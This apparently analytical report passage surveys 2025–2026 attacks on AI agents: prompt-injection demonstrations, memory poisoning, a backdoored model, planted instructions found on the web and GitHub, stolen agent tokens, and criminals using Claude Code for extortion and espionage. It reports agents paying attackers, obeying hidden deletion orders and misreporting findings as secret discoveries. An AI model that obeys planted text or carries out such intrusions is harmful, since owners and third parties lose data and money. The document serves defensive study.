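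Most later demonstrations ended in data theft. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. The attacker only had to send an email. When an employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve internal data and pass it to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

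Later that year the security company Radware found that ChatGPT's Deep Research agent could give attackers data from a connected Gmail account, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reported. OpenAI fixed that flaw too. A year later, Check Point researchers used a different flaw to plant an instruction that made a victim's session use its existing permissions to pass Gmail data to another ChatGPT account, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026).

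Even a product with carefully designed limits on outgoing data can leak. Claude's web tool opens only addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned, which is meant to stop an attacker from sending data out in an address. Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a hole in this restriction and made Claude disclose a user's name, city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the hole. None of these cases involved damage to the computer.

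These demonstrations are weak evidence of how vulnerable the average product is, because researchers publish the attacks that work. Testing a fixed set of products gives better evidence. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported that researchers examined seven popular browsers with built-in agents and tricked four into handing over personal data.

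### Four cases from July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, groups four pieces of research, published within about ten days in July 2026, on a browser assistant, an agent's memory, a downloadable model and the connectors that link agents to other services. Constantin attributes all four to one flaw, but the attacker controls something different in each, and one wasn't an attack.

Manifold Security found that another extension in the same browser could make the browser assistant Claude for Chrome start any of nine built-in tasks, including ones that read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attacker needed the user to install the other extension but did not have to plant text for the model, so the case is closer to stolen access than to prompt injection. The Hacker News (2026) checked the current version and found that an approval box still appeared in the default mode,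 but not in the "Act without asking" mode. Anthropic had restricted outside extensions to the built-in tasks in May, after an earlier flaw, but had not fixed this one by July 14.

Attacks on memory can do harm long after the agent has read the planted text. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes attempts to plant memories, without the user noticing, in OpenClaw and in agents built with Anthropic's developer tools. In *Sleeper Memory Poisoning* (2026), an experiment from May, assistants stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. When an assistant later retrieved the memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

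An attack on memory succeeds only if the agent stores the false memory, retrieves it and acts on it, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates for each stage. For example, if storing is nearly certain and the assistant retrieves the false memory a hypothetical half of the time, the attack succeeds about 30% to 44% of the time. Storing is not always this easy, because it can be hard to trick an agent into overwriting memories it keeps in protected files.

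Ordinary benchmarks miss these delayed effects because they end when the agent finishes its task. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, began to fill this gap in July with 1,227 hand-checked cases that follow adversarial text from its entry into an agent's memory to its effects on later behaviour.

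In the third case, the attacker altered the model itself. According to ThreatCluster (2026), a security news service, Katie Paxton-Fear spent less than $100 to give a freely downloadable model a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that its creator can trigger. The altered model could run an attacker's code. Someone who downloaded it would have an agent that was compromised before it read any web pages. The low price shows that money is no obstacle to making such a model, but it does not show how many people would download it.

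PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors for about six weeks and found that 931 of them, or 37%, changed. Twenty-one read-only connectors gained the ability to create, edit or delete data. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24, including 4 that could delete or overwrite data. PromptArmor, which sells a service that monitors such changes, did not show that anyone had exploited them. Still, if an owner approved a read-only connector in May, a hijacker might have been able to use it to delete files by July.

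### Control of the machine

Fewer experiments gave the attacker control of the owner's computer. In *Friendly Fire* (2026), Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI check whether somebody else's code was safe, a job that companies advertise. The attacker controlled that code, and the agent ran the attacker's program on the user's computer despite the products' existing safeguards.

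The institute concludes that better models can't fix the problem, and advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data and can also run code or reach sensitive systems. It doesn't consider human approval a solution, because people who see many requests tend to approve them without much thought. One successful demonstration can prove that a safeguard is fallible, but such a broad recommendation also requires some idea of how often the attack works. David C shares the institute's doubts about models but advises designers to limit what a confused agent can do, which would still allow agents that can do little harm.

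At a security conference in August 2026, Zenity Labs showed attacks on browser agents from five companies. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that the attacks could steal information, take over accounts and, in some cases, control the user's device.

An attacker who can run programs on a computer can wipe it or search it for passwords and keys. The *Friendly Fire* attack would force the owner of a spare computer without credentials to reinstall its software, but on a programmer's everyday laptop it could expose the keys to a company's systems.

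Some attacks don't involve the owner's computer. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (July 2026) disclosed a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which companies use to automate office work. If an employee clicked a link, the attacker got a new agent inside the company that had the employee's access and acted without asking for approval. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

More of these demonstrations show wider harm than damage to the machine, but that isn't evidence of what criminals prefer. Researchers choose targets that will interest vendors and the public, and a stolen mailbox is a more interesting result to present at a conference than a wiped laptop. The demonstrations do establish that an attacker can get at data and accounts while leaving the machine intact. They usually stop at the first victim, so they don't measure the harm to the people named in a stolen mailbox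 or to the customers of a hijacked company.

### Openly malicious users

An attacker who runs an agent gives it harmful orders openly, so the question is whether the agent refuses. AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark, tests this with 110 openly malicious tasks, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. It measures both how often agents refuse and how much of each task they complete, because an agent that agrees but fails does less harm than one that succeeds. Several leading models of the time carried out many of the tasks without being tricked into it.

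By 2025, agents resisted attacks from the person giving them orders better than attacks through outsiders' text. In the competition with 1.8 million attempts, direct attacks got agents to produce prohibited content 4.8% of the time, compared with 15.9% for indirect attacks. For breaches of confidentiality, the rates were 7.8% and 29.8%. The participants who attacked directly were trying to get around the rules, often at length, so their success rates don't measure how an agent responds to a plain request for help with a crime.

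The answer in 2026 also depends on which version of a model the attacker can get. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra protections that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. In behavioural tests, Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at resisting misuse and tended to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. This problem is hard for any agent that does security work, because a professional tester and an attacker may make exactly the same request.

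An attacker whose model refuses to help can also switch to another, as Hofer and colleagues did. They used language models to write the planted text for their experiments. Models with more safety training sometimes refused, and the researchers got around this by choosing a different model.

Openly malicious requests are also the easiest kind to recognise. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that ChemCrow, a chemistry research agent, blocked a request that named nerve gas but answered when they described the substance differently. Someone who wants an agent's help with a crime has every reason to make their request less openly malicious than those in a benchmark.

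## Hijacking attempts seen outside the laboratory

Some evidence of how often attackers try to hijack agents is public, because anyone can find the instructions that attackers plant on web pages. Several teams searched for these instructions and published their results in 2026.

### Planted text on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They took the pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and added a few thousand results from two search services for internet-connected machines. The same phrases also appear in tutorials and news articles, so the researchers reviewed all 31,206 matches, singly or in groups, and confirmed 15,387 as instructions to an AI system. Some instructions had more than one aim, so the rows below add up to more than 15,387.

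| Aim of the instruction | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the AI system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

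Site owners wrote 81% of the instructions found in the Common Crawl pages, and under 2% came from visitors' comments and posts. Many of these owners apparently want to keep AI companies from copying their sites, whereas the attacker in a typical hijacking test is an outsider who wants something from the agent's owner. Only 13 instructions were meant to obtain secrets. Another 157, listed in the table as disruption, were meant to make the AI system run commands, some of which would delete files or databases.

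At these rates, an agent that opened 100 random pages a day would come across a planted instruction of any kind about once every three and a half years, and one designed to obtain secrets less than once every 3,000 years. But agents don't open pages at random, and an attacker can put a page where agents with a particular task are likely to find it.

Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing planted instructions. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its original structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The task was only to write a summary, so the usual harm from following the instructions would have been a bad summary.

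In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of several Common Crawl snapshots, each holding two to three billion pages. It first looked for common phrases, then had its Gemini model judge whether the text was out of place on the page, and then had people check the results. It found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to turn agents away. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and several tried to make an assistant delete all the files on its user's machine. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work and attributed most of them to individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. It reported no successful attack.

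Google also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it didn't give the number of pages, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and all private email, and the EchoLeak demonstration against Microsoft's Copilot needed only an email.

### Cases from security companies

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases from the company's monitoring data. In one, an attacker used hidden text on a website to try to make visiting agents send $5,000 through PayPal. In others, attackers tried to make agents buy running shoes, donate money or delete a database.

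The most elaborate case was a scam advertisement for military glasses, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad checker to approve the ad. If this had worked, the victims would have been shoppers, who are third parties. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad checker in actual use.

Across all its data, Unit 42 found that 28.6% of attempts aimed to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation. It didn't say how many attempts these percentages represent. Six, three and two cases out of 21 would give almost the same figures, but the sample could also be much larger. Unit 42 rated severity by the attacker's intent because it had little information about which attempts worked. A hidden instruction for an agent to delete its database therefore counts as critical even if no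 agent would obey it.

In April, Forcepoint, another security company, published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Its researcher Sewani found the ten cases by searching live websites for four phrases. Two were attempts to get money, and one was an attempt to make an agent delete what looks like a backup folder. Instructions on another site asked for a secret key, but they also told AI systems not to give away a "flag", the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle, so whoever wrote them may only have wanted to stop players from cheating. Several of the rest were meant to get publicity for the site's owner or to produce absurd output, including a poem about corn.

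Forcepoint has described these ten finds as "working attacks", although Sewani doesn't identify an agent that obeyed any of them. Forcepoint was more careful in an earlier post, *Invisible Prompts Turn AI Summaries into Attack Vectors*, which said that the attacks the company had observed still needed a person to click on something, paste a command or open a file.

The companies' cases can't simply be added together because some of them overlap. The site that requested $5,000 appears in both Unit 42's list and Forcepoint's, and the running-shoe site appears again in a report by a third company, Zscaler.

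### Attacks on coding agents

Attackers have more to gain on GitHub, where many projects use agents to sort problem reports and review proposed changes. Anyone with an account can write a report, and the agents that read it often have credentials for the project.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub reports, proposed changes and comments, most of them from June to September 2026, for text that agents receive but GitHub doesn't display to people. About 4.9 million items contained such text. Two rounds of automatic classification reduced these to 13,141. The researchers then removed text that came from projects' own templates and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand. They found 2,281 instructions meant for AI agents, two thirds of which were projects' messages to their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3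 million items searched. They also found attacks in the introductory files of four projects.

Before the review, the classifier had labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but only 32 were. A company that published the classifier's figure would have overstated the number of attacks more than twentyfold.

The 43 attacks were more purposeful than most of the text on the open web. Nineteen tried to steal credentials or other secrets from the agent, and 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran. In nine cases the author had evidently studied the project's setup, because the text named the agent's actual tools or output fields. Sixteen tried to use the agent for a side job, though some were petty. One account posted the same bait in eleven of its own projects to make visiting agents promote its work, and one person wanted a million points in a small online game.

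Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, or about eight. None succeeded after the researchers removed a common type of hidden comment from the text. These tests show what the attacks could have done but don't establish what happened when the real agents read them.

The researchers' low count is more believable because they work for Radware, a security company with little to gain from reporting that attacks are rare. But they counted only hidden text, so they would have missed the hijacking of Cline's agent, which began with the visible title of a report. Even if such attacks are very rare, one can cause widespread harm if it reaches an agent with a publishing key.

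### Attempts to make agents pay

In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns, only one of which involved a request for money. In that campaign, the attacker built a website that looked like software documentation and filled it with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help might find it. The attacker used hidden text to tell the agent that it had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The site accepted cards and the cryptocurrency ether, and offered the same licence to human visitors.

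Zscaler didn't document any payment by an agent outside its own tests. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suggested that these payments might have come from earlier attacks. Zscaler's report doesn't include information about card payments, so it doesn't establish whether anyone lost money.

To see whether the trick could work, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, with no spending limit. It tried 26 models in a sandbox, and four of them paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler called the results of its tests "measurable real-world impact", but the sandbox used no real money.

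If an agent did pay, its owner would lose $3, far less than a used laptop costs. But the attacker chooses the amount, and it was $5,000 on the site that both Unit 42 and Forcepoint listed.

The second campaign used a fake website for DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The attackers hid text in the site to persuade AI systems that it was official, so that they would recommend it to people. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one setup and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. The user of a deceived agent might then trust the fake site with an account, even if the agent itself lost nothing.

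Other publications overstated these findings. The headline of Paganini (2026), *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, presents as a real-world event something that happened only in the sandbox. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the campaigns caused financial losses and classifies the harm as real. Anyone who uses such a database to count incidents will include a loss that Zscaler never reported.

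### Why successes are hard to find

Researchers can find planted text by searching a web archive for a list of phrases, but a successful hijacking happens in someone's private session. That person may not notice it, especially if the only trace is a small purchase that looks legitimate. The company that runs the agent may have records but has little reason to publish them, so the absence of known victims is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears.

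Security companies have the opposite incentive. Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler all sell protection against malicious websites, so their reports on planted text are also advertising. The individual cases they report are still useful because other people can check that the text exists. Their claims about how dangerous the text is deserve more doubt, particularly when the only evidence is what the person who planted it intended.

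More capable attackers appear to be interested. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target agents. Forcepoint's earlier post cites intelligence that APT28 and Lazarus, hacking groups linked to Russia and North Korea, were testing hidden instructions. Google predicted in April that attacks would become more frequent and sophisticated, because agents can now do more for whoever controls them and automation is making attacks cheaper. These reports do not establish how many attacks have succeeded, but they suggest that future attacks may be more sophisticated than the amateurish text of early 2026.

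### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an attacker planted an instruction in an AI programming assistant, Amazon Q Developer, rather than in a web page. People had installed the assistant's extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code nearly a million times. In its security bulletin, Amazon traced the breach to a token in the system that builds the extension, which had wider permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the project, and Amazon then released the altered extension as version 1.84.0.

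The code the attacker added was supposed to start the Q agent on the user's computer with an instruction to delete the user's files. The same instruction was to use any Amazon cloud credentials on the computer to delete servers, stored data and user accounts. Deleting those cloud resources could have done harm beyond the computer itself, by shutting down a business and cutting off its customers.

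Amazon said that an error in the code stopped the instruction from running and that no customer's resources were affected. Some users told the news site BleepingComputer that the code did run but caused no damage. Amazon replaced the credentials, removed the code and issued a clean version. The attacker told another news site, 404 Media, that the purpose was to expose the company's poor security. The only known harm was that a tampered product was distributed and had to be replaced. The number of people who received that version was probably well below the total number of installations.

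Better resistance to prompt injection might not have helped here, because the extension would have given the agent the instruction as if it were the user's own request, rather than as text in a stranger's document. The attacker first needed access to Amazon's code, and the agent was a way to use that access to do harm on other people's computers and accounts.

### Alibaba Cloud's messages to agents

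Companies can also send instructions to their own customers' agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer whose agent was making routine queries through the Chinese cloud company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, many queries began returning errors that contained a long message written for an AI agent. The message requested the user's login name and email address, the computer's IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions.

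Alibaba Cloud confirmed in early December that it had sent the text. It said an agent's frequent requests had triggered a control against automated abuse, and that it wanted the information only to distinguish suspicious traffic from ordinary use. It promised to stop returning countermeasures as prompts, and to use any countermeasure only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use. This explanation is incomplete, because the developer could later get the same text with a single request, although another forum user could not reproduce it.

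The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no sign that any agent did. Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any.

Many site owners in Khodayari and colleagues' search also used planted instructions to detect or deter AI visitors, but Alibaba Cloud was dealing with a paying customer and asked for data unrelated to the customer's queries. Whatever the company's motive, an agent that complied would have served the company's aim at its owner's expense. Letting the agent trust only established services would not have made the owner safer, because the developer's checks indicated that the text came from Alibaba Cloud's own systems over an authenticated connection.

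## Cases of stolen access to agents

An attacker with a stolen token can bypass an agent's model, so training the model to resist prompt injection doesn't help. The mail service or customer database that receives the attacker's requests checks that the token is valid, but usually not who is using it.

An attacker who gets into an agent's control panel can give the model orders as if they were the owner. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions in web pages, emails and other outside material, but they also train them to do what the owner asks, and an order typed into the owner's chat window looks like the owner's. The model may still refuse a plainly criminal order, but exporting a contact list or forwarding invoices looks like ordinary work.

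### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Businesses connected it to their other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each connection relied on a token, and in August 2025 an attacker stole the tokens.

The thefts from Salesforce took place between 8 and 18 August, according to Google's account of the investigation, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attacker exported large volumes of data from many companies and then searched it for passwords and keys to cloud services such as Amazon's. Google judged that the attacker's main purpose was to find such credentials. One set of stolen tokens could therefore give the attacker access to systems that had never been connected to Drift.

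Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. These organisations were Drift's owners in the sense that the agent worked for them. The third parties were the people named in the organisations' records, and Google did not say how many there were.

According to the security company Field Effect, Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August. The next day, 12 days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. The attacker had also taken refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire, so short-lived access tokens alone would not have shut the attacker out.

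Salesloft at first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens too. The attacker could reach only the mailboxes connected to Drift, not others at the same company.

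Nobody reported damage to a computer, and the stolen tokens would still have worked if every affected company had replaced all its machines on 10 August. But the attacker apparently never used Drift's model, and stolen access to an ordinary program with the same connections would have been just as dangerous. The case is good evidence of the harm that an agent's connections make possible, but it doesn't show what an agent's own abilities add to that harm.

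### Exposed OpenClaw panels

The OpenClaw panels that Jamieson O'Reilly warned about gave outsiders access to the agent's credentials and control of the agent itself. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a researcher who in January found hundreds of panels open to the internet. The researcher read credentials for connected applications, then used the panel's chat window to get the agent to use its tools, which led to full administrative control of the container, the isolated environment the agent ran in.

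An attacker with the same access could have wiped whatever was in the container, but the agent's access to connected services was probably more valuable. O'Reilly warned in a post, reported by Krebs on Security, that an intruder could copy months of private messages and attachments from every connected service and message the owner's contacts while posing as the owner. The contacts would have no reason to suspect a message that came from the right account in the middle of an existing conversation.

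Published counts of exposed agents soon grew much larger. In February, *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, from the security company SecurityScorecard, reported tens of thousands, with 35.4% of those observed flagged as vulnerable. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, then put the number at more than 135,000, well above counts published earlier the same day. He took the jump as a sign of how fast OpenClaw was spreading, but a more complete search could equally explain such a large change within a day.

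None of these figures is a count of victims, because an agent that answers requests from the internet may still require a password, and a vulnerable agent may not have been attacked.

O'Reilly came closer to showing what real users would fall for. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, he published an add-on for OpenClaw that promised to help people think like Elon Musk, and inflated its download count by 4,000 to make it look popular. The add-on was harmless and showed anyone who used it a message saying he had broken in, but a criminal's add-on could have had access to whatever the agent could see. O'Reilly said that all the flaws he found had been problems in ordinary software for decades.

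### Agent keys on Moltbook

Moltbook, the site where agents post and reply to one another, left its whole database open to the public at the end of January 2026. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the data. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists 1.5 million exposed agent keys, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents.

Far fewer people were at risk than there were keys, because only about 17,000 owners had registered the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Someone with a Moltbook key could post and send messages as the agent, but could not use the key to get into the owner's mailbox or computer. Okta's *Agents run amok* suggests that a thief might have used a popular agent to promote a cryptocurrency scam. Some of the private messages contained keys for OpenAI's models, and those keys would have worked anywhere.

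The ability to change posts was probably more dangerous than the keys, because an attacker could have used it to plant instructions for thousands of agents at once. Moltbook's first repairs stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive data, but Wiz then edited a post to prove that outsiders could still change posts.

Moltbook closed the last gap a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact. Wiz deleted the data it had seen and reported no abuse by anyone else. But O'Reilly had found the same fault independently, so at least two outsiders noticed it while the site was new, and a thief who noticed it would have had no reason to report it.

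### Vercel

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts web applications for other companies, disclosed a breach that began with Context.ai, a service one of its employees used. SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users’ data* (2026) describes the service as using AI to automate business tasks. The security company Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware that infected Context.ai in about February.

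According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used access gained from Context.ai to take over the employee's Google account, and through it the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then reached internal systems and read some customers' environment variables, which are settings an application needs to run. Vercel's customers can mark a variable as sensitive so that no one can read it back, and the attacker obtained only unmarked ones. These can still include database passwords and signing keys, so Vercel told customers to replace all the unmarked ones. It warned that deleting a Vercel account wouldn't be enough, because a stolen password would still give access to the database.

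Vercel first identified what it called a limited subset of affected customers and later added a small number of others, but it did not publish a total. It said the compromise of Context.ai might have affected hundreds of that tool's users at many organisations. The damage could have spread much further if the attacker had altered the software packages that Vercel publishes for other programmers. Vercel checked the packages with GitHub, Microsoft and others and found no tampering. It closed the incident on 16 October, six months after disclosing it.

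Vercel's customers were third parties who had not chosen Context.ai, and most had probably never heard of it. As with Drift, the attacker needed the AI tool only for its permissions, although the malware did infect a machine at Context.ai.

### Stolen model access

Some thieves use stolen keys to run a model at the key owner's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking (LLM stands for large language model). The expense is either the provider's fees or computing time on the owner's own server. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that hackers were collecting AI access tokens for this purpose.

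OpenCode, a free programming agent, has a service called Console that stores a team's keys for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Poireault (2026) reports in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* that on 16 October someone got into a system that OpenCode was about to retire and may have taken stored keys. OpenCode linked the breach to a distillation attack, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model on them.

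OpenCode said 1.4% of Console users were affected, but it has not said how many people use Console. Its chief executive had claimed about 13 million monthly users for OpenCode as a whole. That figure can't be used to calculate how many people were affected, because the breach did not involve the main program.

Users soon posted their bills. One reported $400 in charges from Anthropic, and 新智元's *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026), a Chinese news report, mentions another who lost more than $1,700. Some accounts automatically bought more credit when they ran out, so losses could exceed the original balance. It is unclear how much the model companies refunded. 杨 (2026), in *OpenCode 遭攻击*, describes a user whose Google bill reached about €200 and whose project Google then suspended for excessive abuse, although the thief had made the requests.

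The theft was discovered quickly. Some users received usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic before OpenCode emailed everyone affected the next day. Anthropic cancelled all the Claude keys it suspected had leaked.

### An attack agent that runs on other people's models

Unlike the distillation thieves, who apparently wanted a model's answers, the attackers that the security company Symantec described in October 2026 wanted a model to run break-ins for them. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Over the summer, an attack agent found the decoy and sent it the complete instructions meant for a real model. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the agent was supposed to look for new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It could take up to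 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

The stolen model would choose each step, and the attacker's own software would carry it out. The account's owner would pay for the planning, and unrelated people would suffer the break-ins. At a hypothetical two cents per step, a full run of 100,000 steps would cost the owner $2,000. The attacker would also stay anonymous, since the model company would see only the owner's account, and any ban would fall on the owner.

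Most of the theft described above did not require a model, but this agent did, so a model's refusals could in principle have stopped it. The attackers expected refusals and included text meant to override them. An owner who runs a downloaded model on an open server may not have this protection at all.

Symantec's evidence shows what the attackers intended. The decoy did not carry out any of the instructions (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*), so it can't show whether the agent would have worked or had succeeded elsewhere. The decoy also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were searches for open models, attempts to use stolen keys or probes for exposed settings files, so the total is not a count of this agent's attacks. Symantec considered none of the individual techniques new, but thought that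 combining them in a self-directing agent would let less skilled people run a broad campaign. The espionage and extortion campaigns that attackers ran with their own agents are a better test of that claim than a decoy.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Access obtained | Time to detection | Third parties harmed | Machine damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Customer records and some email | 11 days from first known theft to Salesloft's confirmation | People in the records of possibly 700 or more organisations; no count | None reported |
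| OpenClaw panels | Credentials, messages and control of the agent | Unknown | None confirmed | None reported, though possible |
| Moltbook | 1.5 million agent keys, with power to edit posts | Unknown; fixed about 3 hours after Wiz made contact | None confirmed | None reported |
| Vercel | An employee's accounts, then customers' passwords and keys | About 2 months from the malware infection to disclosure | Some of Vercel's customers; no total | None reported beyond the infection |
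| OpenCode | Paid use of models | A day or less | None confirmed | None reported |
| Symantec's decoy | Use of a model, had it been real | Not applicable | None confirmed | None |

The last column is weaker evidence than it appears, because an attacker who steals a token usually wants to keep using it, and wrecking a machine would alert the owner. A collection of stolen-access cases will therefore include few wrecked machines, and finding more would require looking at sabotage and ransomware.

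The detection times suggest why stolen data can be worse for an owner than stolen computing. OpenCode's users saw money leaving their accounts within hours, and cancelling the keys stopped the loss. Drift's customers still had every record the attacker copied, so nothing was visibly missing. Cancelling the tokens on 20 August prevented further copying but could not recover the data already copied, including any passwords that still worked.

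## Cases of attackers running their own agents

Symantec's decoy could not show whether an attack agent would succeed against a real target, but other investigators have seen agents succeed. They could see this because the attackers either used a commercial model whose maker could examine their requests or left their own files where outsiders could read them.

### An extortionist with a coding agent

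In August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* described a criminal who had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand money to keep it private. According to the report, the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including some in healthcare, government, the emergency services and religion.

The criminal set the aims and wrote a file of standing preferences. Claude looked for ways in, collected passwords, helped break into networks and chose which data to take. It then studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

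Ransomware usually encrypts a victim's files, so the victim can't use its computers until it pays or restores a backup. This criminal instead threatened to publish the files, which a backup can't prevent. The stolen records included patients' medical information, social security numbers and bank details. Claude also drew up plans for blackmailing individuals named in the data, who had no say in whether their hospital or employer paid.

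Anthropic banned the accounts but doesn't say whether anyone paid. In a shorter announcement, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), it wrote that the criminal "targeted" at least 17 organisations. The full report confirms theft from several, including a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution, but it's unclear how many lost data in total.

### The espionage campaign

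In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to target about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only "a handful" of successful intrusions and names none of the victims.

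People chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. They also decided when Claude could go from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether it could use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to keep. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six such decisions in each intrusion campaign and that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

In one example in the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the operator worked for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If Claude's shortest times coincided with the operator's shortest, and its longest with the operator's longest, the operator contributed about 3% to 5% of the working time. These percentages don't measure the operator's control, since an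 operator can decide to go ahead with an attack in two minutes.

Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to spend time checking its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The bans may not have ended every intrusion, because the group had apparently given other teams its access to some victims' systems, and those teams may not have needed Claude.

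### The dispute over the 80% to 90% figure

The estimate drew criticism within days. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, who objected that the attackers had used ordinary tools that existing defences could detect, and that Anthropic had published no technical traces for others to look for. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to intervene.

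Others doubted the account itself. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers could get a model to cooperate so readily when other users couldn't, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. The analyst Jeremy Kirk accepted that AI would let attackers work on a larger scale, but told Information Age he wanted to hear from one of the 30 targets.

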